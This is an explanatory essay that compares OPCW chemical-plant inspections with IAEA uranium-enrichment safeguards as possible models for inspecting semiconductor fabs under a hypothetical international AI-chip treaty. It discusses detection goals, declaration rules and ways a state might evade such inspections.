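# OPCW chemical industry inspections as a model for verifying semiconductor fabs

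## Two ways to verify an industry, and why chip factories raise the choice

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states are keeping their promise to have no chemical weapons. Its work includes roughly 200 inspections a year of commercial chemical plants, out of about 5,000 declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a comparable job for nuclear material, but it covers fewer sites and gives each much closer attention. Researchers who study how states might one day limit artificial intelligence by treaty have looked to both organisations for ideas about inspecting the factories that make computer chips. No such treaty exists. If states wrote one, they would have to choose which of the two systems to follow, and these differ considerably in cost and in how much assurance they can provide.

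### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, the treaty has 193 member states, or "states parties". Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

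Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits members never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, never to help anyone else do so, and to destroy any they have. The difficulty is in defining a chemical weapon. Under Article II, it is any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form one), unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A tank of phosgene can therefore be an industrial feedstock or a chemical weapon, depending on what its holder intends to do with it. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the general purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not any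 list names the chemical.

A case from 2026 shows how broadly the criterion applies. Five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South and Central American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's lists, but the Director-General held in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, wherever the chemical came from. Routine verification is much narrower. Inspectors work from lists and would have no reason to look for epibatidine on an ordinary visit. The drafters thus paired a broad prohibition with a short set of things that inspectors can check, and a treaty on chips would probably need both.

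Inspectors verifying the ban on chemical weapons visit working chemical plants because civilian industry can be used to make weapons. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in the First World War, and all three are now ingredients of commercial products. The OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* warns that a state could repurpose an existing factory for a weapons programme, which inspectors would miss if they visited only arsenals. Plant visits don't show what happens to chemicals after they leave the plant. In December 2026 the OPCW issued guidelines to help chemical companies check their customers because buyers can divert chemicals they bought legally, as Indian Chemical News reported in *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). Chips are small and valuable, and can be moved at least as easily as chemicals.

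### National Authorities and the four classes of site

The OPCW, based in The Hague, employs about 500 people, around 100 of them inspectors. It deals with member states rather than directly with companies. Article VII obliges each state to set up a National Authority, a government office that handles communication with the OPCW. Britain's is in the energy department, DESNZ, which draws its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Each year, member states declare their relevant plant sites to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations.

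These visits are called Article VI inspections, after the part of the treaty that deals with permitted activities, or industry inspections. They are cooperative. The inspection team verifies a declaration and, by the OPCW's description, does not take an investigative approach. A member that suspects another of cheating can instead request a challenge inspection, which can reach any place in the suspected state at short notice.

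How closely the OPCW scrutinizes a site depends on which of four classes it belongs to. Three of the classes correspond to the Schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says states chose the chemicals based on toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility.

| Class of site | What puts a site in it | Examples | Verification under Article VI |
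|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons or a high potential for such use, and little or no permitted use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Systematic on-site inspection, plus monitoring by instruments on the site |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (a mustard gas precursor), arsenic trichloride | Data monitoring and on-site verification |
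| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that pose some risk and that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | Data monitoring and on-site verification |
| Other chemical production facility (OCPF) | Synthesis of unlisted organic chemicals above a set tonnage | A plant making over 200 tonnes a year | Data monitoring and "eventual" on-site verification |

OCPFs are most of the sites open to inspection, and they are the class of greatest interest for chips. A site is listed for what it might be able to make, even if its declared products are harmless. The threshold drops from 200 tonnes to 30 for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because these elements are found in the weapons in the first row of the table. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A plant that handles these elements at scale has some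 of the equipment and experience that a weapons maker would want. Inspectors check the site's declaration and, in particular, verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. They can visit a declared site only if its activity is above a separate inspection threshold, which for some classes is higher than the declaration threshold.

### The IAEA and uranium enrichment

The IAEA was founded in 1957. The nuclear counterpart to the Chemical Weapons Convention is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

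These checks are most demanding at enrichment plants. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238; only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so the operator connects many of them in a cascade, each stage feeding the next. The same centrifuges can continue past 5 per cent to weapons grade if the operator feeds the product back in or reconnects the pipes. Enriching uranium to reactor grade already takes well over half of the separating work that a bomb requires.

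The IAEA verifies the nuclear industry by tracking nuclear material. Uranium that enters a plant must either leave as product or waste or still be inside, so inspectors can weigh containers, take samples and check whether the plant's records account for all of it. Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and data links. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

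Roughly speaking, the OPCW spot-checks declarations at most chemical sites instead of trying to audit a substance as the IAEA does. Visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs last no more than 24 hours unless the host state agrees to an extension. The OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* describes these visits as more qualitative than those to Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors also check quantities in some of the records.

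### Fabs, scanners and the case for inspecting them

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips. It builds the circuits in layers, repeating the same steps dozens of times. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, and etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. The machine that projects the pattern is called a scanner, and its light limits how fine the circuits can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the next finest, using a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Older scanners print coarser circuits, which are good enough for many cars and household appliances.

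Fabs are of interest because AI computing is hard to verify at later stages. If a treaty capped the computing power that a state could devote to AI, inspectors might search for data centres, the buildings full of chips where developers train AI systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it more reliable to track the chips themselves, because the chip supply chain is narrow. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and improved methods of distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one. They propose locating each AI chip at some starting point, for example by monitoring the fab where it is made, and keeping watch on it from then on.

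*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names the OPCW as a precedent and suggests what inspectors could do in a fab. They could look for EUV scanners, which show that a fab can make the latest generation of chips, and estimate the fab's maximum output from the number of scanners and the floor area. If the treaty required chips to carry a built-in control, such as one that reports forbidden uses, inspectors could also take samples from the production line, perhaps half-finished, and check for the control.

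The argument holds for capacity, because a scanner is large and hard to overlook in a room that inspectors may enter. But the same scanner can print both phone processors and AI processors, so a count of scanners sets an upper limit on forbidden production without showing that any took place. The line between EUV and DUV is also blurry, because a fab with immersion DUV can expose a layer several times to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows, at greater cost. Fab inspections also come too late for chips already in circulation, a problem that Wasil and colleagues raise for any scheme that depends on new hardware.

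The chemical analogy also has weak points. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast is a little unfair to the OPCW, since most of the sites it can inspect make products with civilian uses, but it does hold for what inspectors look for. At an OCPF the forbidden item is a Schedule 1 chemical, which a sample can reveal, while a fab has no forbidden item until a treaty defines one.

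Another difference, which may matter more, is how risk relates to commercial value. The Schedules run, broadly, from high risk and little commerce to low risk and a lot of commerce, so the OPCW can be strictest where hardly anyone does business. In chips, by contrast, the fabs of greatest concern to a treaty on AI are also among the most valuable factories in the world, with the most secrets that an inspection could expose.

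### Four things to compare

Judging whether the OPCW's methods would suit fabs better than the IAEA's requires comparing them on four measures that are easy to confuse. Visit frequency is how often an inspector comes to a given site. Depth is what the inspector may see and do there, and for how long. Burden includes the disruption to the factory and the inspectorate's budget, which the OPCW measures partly in inspector-days (one inspector working on an inspection for one day). Assurance, the only one of the four worth having for its own sake, is the chance that a violation would be detected in time to matter.

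Inspectors can watch one factory constantly and still have no assurance about a factory somewhere else. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a single missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

An invented example helps keep the four apart. Suppose 12 states have signed a treaty on AI chips and declared 300 fabs between them. Thirty of the fabs use EUV lithography, 120 have immersion DUV at best, and 150 have only older tools. The largest state has 60 fabs and the smallest has 5. These figures are not estimates of the real industry.

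Even this modest treaty would strain a system in which states inspect one another, because 12 states make 132 pairings of inspector and inspected. Past multilateral treaties have used inspectors from an international institution more often than bilateral ones. Among the 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, multilateral agreements did so about 47 per cent of the time and bilateral agreements about 5 per cent.

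If the hypothetical inspectorate has enough money for 30 visits a year, it could spread them evenly over the 300 fabs and visit each one once a decade on average. It could instead visit each EUV fab every year and never visit the other 270. The total cost and the depth of each visit would be about the same under either plan. Which plan gives more assurance depends on where a state would choose to cheat, whether a visit would expose the cheating, and how long the other states could safely go without knowing about it.

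## Deciding what inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon

Nobody can judge whether 30 visits a year are enough until the treaty's members decide what inspectors should be able to detect. The members need to set three figures: how large a violation must be to matter, how long it may go undetected, and how likely inspectors should be to detect it in that time. The IAEA has used such figures since 1977. The OPCW appears to inspect chemical plants without them, and negotiators of a chip treaty would have trouble agreeing on even the size of violation that matters.

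### The IAEA's detection goals

The objective of the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but the agreement does not define the key terms. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of technical experts spent several years working on definitions and proposed numbers in 1977. The group offered the numbers, and the IAEA accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

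A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for processing losses. The timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect a violation. It is tied to the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, as it assumes that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

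| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or another compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

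The quantities and conversion times are current and come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. The 2022 edition does not list them among its safeguards concepts because the IAEA now plans state by state. The IAEA identifies the ways each state could obtain material for a bomb, then sets targets for each one, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

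The 2001 glossary used two levels of detection probability, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 per cent. Inspectors use these levels to decide how many items to check. The real chance of detection can be lower, because an instrument may fail to recognise a falsified item. To limit false alarms, the agency usually sets its statistical tests so that an honest plant has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing to have lost material.

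Cochran's paper criticizes both the significant quantities and the detection goals. His colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. They estimated that a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal, since Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a one-month detection goal would therefore let a state finish its weapon parts before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. Even perfect detection within ten days would leave too little time for the IAEA's staff to report to their board, let alone for diplomacy to work. In practice, tight budgets and reluctant member states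 kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

These are serious objections to the values, but they also show why values are worth having. The IAEA had published its goals, so Cochran could demonstrate that the system fell short of them.

### Safeguards at a centrifuge plant, step by step

A centrifuge plant receives uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. It arrives in steel cylinders. Operators connect a cylinder to a feed station, pass the gas through the cascades, and collect two streams at withdrawal stations: the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, called tails. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three violations that inspectors must detect in time:

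- **Diversion:** someone removes declared uranium from the flow through the plant.
- **Excess production:** the plant enriches uranium that nobody declared, to its normal level.
- **Over-enrichment:** the plant enriches uranium beyond its declared maximum, above all to weapons grade.

**Design information.** A state must send the IAEA preliminary plans as soon as it decides to build a plant, and inspectors may visit before construction starts. They return throughout the plant's life to check the pipes and valves against the drawings and look for any point where an operator could feed in or draw off gas unrecorded. They also assess how much the plant could produce. These checks are meant to detect excess production and over-enrichment, either of which may need connections that aren't in the declared design.

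**Material balance accounting.** Once the plant runs, inspectors check that its material accounts balance, both for total uranium and for uranium-235. They do the full check once a year, usually with either monthly visits or several unannounced ones in between. All receipts and shipments must be open to verification, and inspectors aim to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. They weigh cylinders, often on the operator's scales after testing these with sealed weights, and send samples to a laboratory.

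Some plants also use a "mailbox", to which the operator electronically reports each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it. The operator cannot withdraw the report and then holds the cylinder in place for a set period. Any false figure risks detection because the operator has to commit to it before knowing which cylinders the inspectors will choose.

Accounting is meant to catch diversion, but a thief can evade it in two ways. They can falsify the records and hope that inspectors do not measure the emptied cylinder, or keep the records accurate and take so little that the loss looks like measurement error. No material balance comes out at exactly zero, so the IAEA checks whether the gap is larger than error would explain, typically using a threshold of two or three standard deviations.

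The larger the plant, the more uranium or plutonium could go missing within that margin. Cochran gives the example of reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel and whose accounts are typically out by 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, could lose 4 to 8 kg a year within that error, or up to one significant quantity. A commercial plant ten times the size could lose that much in about a month.

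Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at each visit, so they seal the cylinders they have checked to guard against diversion. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can concentrate on the other cylinders. To guard mainly against excess production, cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations can record whether anyone attaches an undeclared cylinder.

**Swipe samples.** Since 1996, inspectors have also wiped surfaces inside the cascade halls with cotton cloth. Even a well-run plant sheds microscopic particles, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single one. Swipes can therefore reveal over-enrichment, such as a particle enriched to 60 per cent in a plant that declares 5 per cent, even long afterwards. They do little to detect excess production, because undeclared uranium at the normal enrichment leaves the same particles as declared uranium.

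**Unannounced access to the cascade halls.** The operators objected mainly to letting inspectors see the centrifuges, whose design is both a commercial secret and a proliferation risk. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) recounts how disputes over access to sensitive areas helped to delay a model approach for more than a decade. Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia settled the matter in the early 1980s through the project of that name. Inspectors may make a limited number of short-notice visits to the cascade halls at plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. They look for altered pipes and new valves, measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe wall, and take swipe samples. The operator may plan the route so that inspectors see the piping but not the workings of the centrifuges.

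Surprise matters here because over-enrichment can be quick. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant settles into a new mode of production within hours, while the older gaseous diffusion plants take months. A state that knew the date of every visit could in principle make weapons-grade uranium between visits.

According to Miller, these measures together still could not detect excess production as of 2005. Inspectors could not confirm a plant's capacity, so an operator could understate it and run undeclared uranium after the inspectors left. The product would not be usable in a bomb, but a secret plant that started with it could be much smaller. The IAEA's 2019 guide describes newer measures against this, including instruments that track the flow and enrichment of gas in the pipes.

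### What the OPCW's industry visits are meant to establish

Article VI inspections have more modest aims. They are meant to confirm a site's declaration and, as India's National Authority also notes, the absence of Schedule 1 production. DESNZ's guidance to British companies describes the process as a way to build confidence that each state is meeting its obligations and to deter violations. At Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW also wants assurance that chemicals sold for legitimate purposes do not end up in weapons, which is the closest its industry inspections come to the IAEA's concern with diversion.

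The OPCW does not seem to have published a numerical detection goal, such as how much sarin a state could make before verification should detect it, and with what probability. Its many numerical rules mostly restrict the inspectors. For example, a visit to an OCPF requires at least 120 hours' notice, and no such site has to accept more than two a year.

There is some logic to this. The IAEA distinguishes attributes tests, which give a yes-or-no answer, from variables tests, which measure an amount. Whether a plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical is a yes-or-no question, so inspectors need no minimum quantity to answer it. The IAEA also calls deterrence essentially non-quantifiable. But without a goal for how likely inspectors should be to detect a violation, and how soon, it is hard to argue that 200 visits a year are too few, or that 150 would be.

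### Four ways to cheat with a fab

The treaty in the invented example limits "restricted chips", meaning AI processors above an agreed performance. Each state declares its fabs and reports how many restricted chips each one makes. It could break the treaty in four ways:

- **(a) Under-reporting:** a declared fab makes more restricted chips than it reports.
- **(b) Misdescription:** a declared fab misstates what it makes, for example by reporting AI processors as phone processors or by leaving out a control that the treaty requires on each chip.
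- **(c) Scanner removal:** a state moves a scanner from a declared fab to a secret site.
- **(d) An undeclared fab:** a state never declares the factory at all.

The first two resemble excess production and over-enrichment. Inspectors at a declared site have at least some chance of catching the first three, but a visit to a declared fab would reveal an undeclared one only by luck or through purchases that can be traced to it.

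### Why chips have no significant quantity

Uranium has a significant quantity because what states fear comes in units. A government has enough material for one bomb or it does not. Nobody has identified an equivalent threshold for AI, though a treaty could choose one, such as a training run of a certain size. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 arithmetical operations. Suppose the treaty forbids unlicensed runs above that level. The number of chips a violator needs is then:

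chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

With a hypothetical chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a state would need about 9,600 chips to finish a prohibited computation in 30 days, about 3,200 to finish in 90 days, and about 800 to finish in a year. The significant quantity of chips therefore depends on how long the violation can stay hidden, so a chip treaty would have to set the quantity and the detection deadline together. The IAEA's advisers could set the quantity for uranium without first knowing the deadline, because 25 kg of uranium-235 is one bomb's worth whether a state has held it for a month or a year.

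The figure would also go out of date. The IAEA published the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022, since the physics of a bomb had not changed. But chips get faster, and better training methods get the same result from fewer operations, so a threshold that seemed strict when states signed the treaty could be lax a few years later. If states set the threshold at 10^27 operations instead, the 90-day violator would need 320,000 chips rather than 3,200. Choosing a threshold means deciding which AI systems are dangerous, and states may disagree about that more than about anything else in the treaty.

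What inspectors must be able to detect also depends on what a state already owns. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its non-nuclear members no bombs, so even one matters. A chip treaty would probably leave its members with large legal stocks. An extra 3,200 chips would add about 0.3 per cent to a stock of a million, but would be an entire programme for a state with none. Enough slower chips can also substitute for faster ones, though they need more electricity and wiring, whereas uranium enriched to 4 per cent cannot be made into a bomb in any amount without further enrichment.

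States could still agree on a number. The IAEA's quantities are also partly conventions, and they have been useful for decades even though experts have disagreed by a factor of eight about what they should be. States could define a significant quantity as a set number of operations a year and revise it at fixed intervals, but every revision would reopen negotiations over how much computing each state may have.

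### Under-reporting

With a provisional figure of 3,200 chips, the treaty's drafters can ask what inspectors would have to notice. Suppose one of the 30 EUV fabs in the invented example processes 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer carries 60 restricted chips, 40 of which work. To get 3,200 working chips, a violator would need 80 wafers, or one in every 3,000 that the fab processes in a year.

The fab may not need to hide any wafers. Chipmakers discard some of their chips as faulty, and the share varies with the product and the age of the process. This fab makes 1.2 million chips a month, good and bad. If it reported 3,200 good ones as scrap, its declared success rate would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points, and an auditor checking the monthly totals would see nothing odd. False scrap reports could hide diverted chips much as measurement error can hide diverted material at a reprocessing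 plant, but with a wider margin. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the fab to number every chip and destroy the faulty ones under supervision. The IAEA treats fuel pellets without individual identities as bulk material, which it must measure, and fuel assemblies with serial numbers as items, which it can count. Numbering the chips would let inspectors count them as items too.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that detection is early enough if it comes before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. The IAEA's pessimistic method would assume that a data centre is already ready. If packaging, testing and installing the chips takes two months, and the forbidden run takes three, the state gains its advantage five months after the wafers leave the line. Cochran's complaint about diplomacy applies here too. If other states need two months to confront the violator, inspectors have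 three months to detect the loss, and a yearly audit would usually be too late.

Slow diversion is harder still to detect. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken at once, from protracted diversion, in which it is taken in small amounts over an accounting period. Diverting seven wafers a month would supply the 3,200 chips in a year. Late detection would still be useful, because the chips would have years of use left and the other states could insist on their surrender. But those states could not be sure of recovering an AI system already trained on the chips, since it could have been copied.

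### Misdescription

A fab that passes off AI processors as phone processors can still report its wafer count accurately. Inspectors therefore need to find out what is on the wafers, and a single mislabeled wafer can be enough to show that the declaration is false. The quantity that matters under the treaty is still 3,200 chips, but inspectors need to work out how many wafers to examine to find a mislabeled one.

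If 80 of the 20,000 wafers in one month's production are false, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling rule would need to sample 56 wafers for a 20 per cent chance of picking at least one false wafer, 173 for a 50 per cent chance and 568 for a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false wafer they examine, but they might miss a chip that only lacks a required control or is just over the performance limit. The same method would easily catch a fab that had switched half its production, but small batches are harder to detect.

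How often inspectors must visit depends on how long the evidence lasts. An inspection can detect an event only while traces remain, and the IAEA accounts for this when it estimates the chance of detection. Uranium particles can linger in a cascade hall, but a wafer leaves the fab when it is finished. If the false batch spends three months on the line, one visit a year on a random date has a one-in-four chance of falling while it is there. The photomasks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, may stay in storage longer, but the operator can destroy them. If inspectors relied on wafers alone, they would need to visit at least every three months, or the treaty would have to require the fab to set aside samples for them to collect later, much as the mailbox system holds cylinders.

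### Scanner removal

The significant quantity for scanners could be one. Suppose an EUV scanner makes 3,000 exposures a day and a restricted chip needs 20 EUV layers. The scanner can then handle 150 wafers a day, so it could make all the EUV exposures for the violator's 80 wafers in less than a day. There is little reason to be more lenient about immersion DUV scanners, since scanners are individually numbered and easy to count. But a treaty might tolerate the temporary loss of one from one of the 120 fabs that have no more advanced scanners, because immersion DUV is slower at such fine patterns.

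Inspectors also have more time to detect a stolen scanner, because the thief must dismantle it, move it, reinstall it in a clean room and add the other tools that a production line needs, which is likely to take months. Unlike a missing batch of wafers, a missing scanner would still be noticeable at the next visit, so even an annual count would find the loss eventually. If the secret line would need a year to start work, a timeliness goal of six months might be adequate.

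Fab inspectors would need to guard against two tricks known from nuclear inspections. States can "borrow" material from one site to fill a gap at another during an inspection, and the IAEA sometimes visits several sites at once to prevent this. Scanners are hard to move, so borrowing them would be difficult, though a long notice period would make it easier. States can also substitute dummies, such as fake fuel assemblies. An empty scanner casing might fool an inspector who only counts machines, so inspectors would need to see the scanner run or check its serial numbers against the manufacturer's records.

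### An undeclared fab

A significant quantity is of little help with undeclared fabs. Any fab able to make restricted chips at a useful rate would quickly make more than 3,200 of them, and inspectors cannot randomly select a fab that is missing from their list. The IAEA faces the same problem with secret nuclear sites. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggested that it would set its targets for such sites by how often analysts at headquarters carry out particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors make certain visits. Such targets commit the agency to searching at a set frequency but do not specify a probability of detection.

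A chip treaty could adopt the same kind of target. A new fab takes years to build and equip, so the sensible goal would be to find it before it produces its first restricted chips. That would give inspectors more time than they would have for any violation at a declared fab. A fab would also be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. Miller estimated that a secret centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might occupy 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. An advanced fab needs far more space and power, and Wasil and colleagues think satellites could detect it by its shape and heat. Satellites cannot easily show which scanners are inside, however, so a state could disguise a secret EUV fab as one of the 150 fabs in the invented example that declare only older tools.

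## Deciding what each site must declare

If a chip treaty required states to declare only the name and address of each fab, a state could hide EUV scanners in a truthfully declared fab without breaking the rules on declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires little more than this of most chemical sites. A chip treaty would need to require more detail, and the OPCW's experience suggests that many states would submit it late or with errors.

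### How a chemical site enters the system

A company reports to its National Authority, which combines the returns and sends them to the OPCW. Britain's authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The law requires companies, universities and individuals to supply this data. Most handle too little to warrant inspection. In 2025, 66 organisations filed declarations on unlisted organic chemicals, nine on Schedule 2 chemicals and one on Schedule 1 chemicals. Another 253 submissions covered smaller amounts, which only go into national totals.

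States report on each calendar year within 90 days of its end. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, they also send a forecast at least 60 days before the year begins, and must announce any activity they add to the forecast at least five days before it starts. OCPFs need no forecast, so a plant that begins making organic chemicals in January need not appear on the OPCW's list until the end of the following March, almost 15 months later.

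A site must be declared above one threshold and can be inspected above another. The table takes declaration thresholds from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), inspection thresholds from *Thresholds*, a web page by India's National Authority (NACWC), and the number of sites at the end of 2024 from the OPCW's annual report (2025). All thresholds are annual amounts.

| Class of site | Declare above | Inspectable above | Declarable sites | Inspectable sites |
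|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Depends on the type of facility | Every declared facility | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
| OCPF | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in either case | 4,617 | 4,441 |
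| Total | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

The inspection threshold for Schedule 2 sites is ten times the declaration threshold, which helps to explain why only half of the declared sites are inspectable. For OCPFs, the two thresholds differ only at sites that qualify through phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, so nearly all OCPFs are open to inspection. They make up 88 per cent of all inspectable sites.

OCPFs also declare the least. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires states to declare each site's name, owner and location, its main activities, the approximate number of plants on it, and whether its output is under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. A site near the bottom of the middle range could raise its output almost tenfold without changing its declaration. States do not have to name the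 chemicals or describe the equipment.

Such a form protects commercial secrets and places little burden on companies. But it gives inspectors very few statements to test, and almost nothing to compare with another company's records before they arrive.

### Late, outdated and mistaken declarations

In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that filed annual declarations on the previous year met the deadline. Some of these states filed only to say they had nothing to declare. Of the 88 states with something to declare, 68 were on time and ten were more than 30 days late, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The OPCW counts generously, treating a whole submission as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline. It also had to write to eight states that had reported activities the year before and now reported nothing, to ask whether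 those activities had stopped.

States have become more punctual with their declarations, though not steadily. The number that filed late fell from 48 for the 2003 declarations to eight for 2018, then rose to 20 for 2023. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 66 states with declarable activities met the deadline of 31 March 2026, compared with 69 a year earlier. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, a year late.

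Other declarations arrive on time but list the wrong sites. Three of the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 were at sites that turned out not to be inspectable. The OPCW's handbook describes how this happens. A pesticide company may declare that it "produces" a pesticide when it only buys the active ingredient and mixes it, which involves no chemical reaction. A plant may count polymers, which the rules exclude, or sulfuric acid, which contains sulfur but isn't organic. In the past, some states tried to remove a closed site by leaving it out of their annual update, but the OPCW assumed that a site with no update was still running and sent inspectors. In 2008 it advised states to replace their whole list every year, and most now do, which has reduced wasted visits.

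Three wasted visits out of 137 is a low rate, but it doesn't account for sites that are wrongly missing from the list, because inspectors don't visit them. The details for a correctly listed site can also be incomplete. In 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. They recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 of the inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

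### Why most trade figures disagree

From its headquarters in The Hague, the OPCW can best test declarations by comparing trade figures. Each state reports how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it imported from and exported to every other country during the year, so each flow should appear in two declarations. In the 2024 exercise, which covered trade in 2023, states declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. The two governments' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 per cent, and 89 states were involved in at least one disagreement. These differences are too large to be rounding errors, because the OPCW raises a discrepancy only if the difference itself exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

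Yet almost any of these mismatches may have an innocent cause, and the handbook lists dozens. A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January creates a mismatch in both years. One country writes 5,001 tonnes to mean about five thousand, while another uses the comma as a decimal point and reads it as about five. Clerks confuse diethyl phosphite with dimethyl phosphite, or enter Switzerland under the code for Swaziland. An importer names the country that sent the invoice instead of the one that sent the goods. A trader and its customer both report the same delivery. Some authorities add up the quantities on import licences, although companies often ask for more than they buy.

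A state planning to make weapons would also have good reason to keep its paperwork consistent. If it imported a precursor openly and diverted it afterwards, it and the exporting country could both report the same correct figure. Comparing their figures tests whether the chemical crossed the border as declared, but cannot show what happened to it next.

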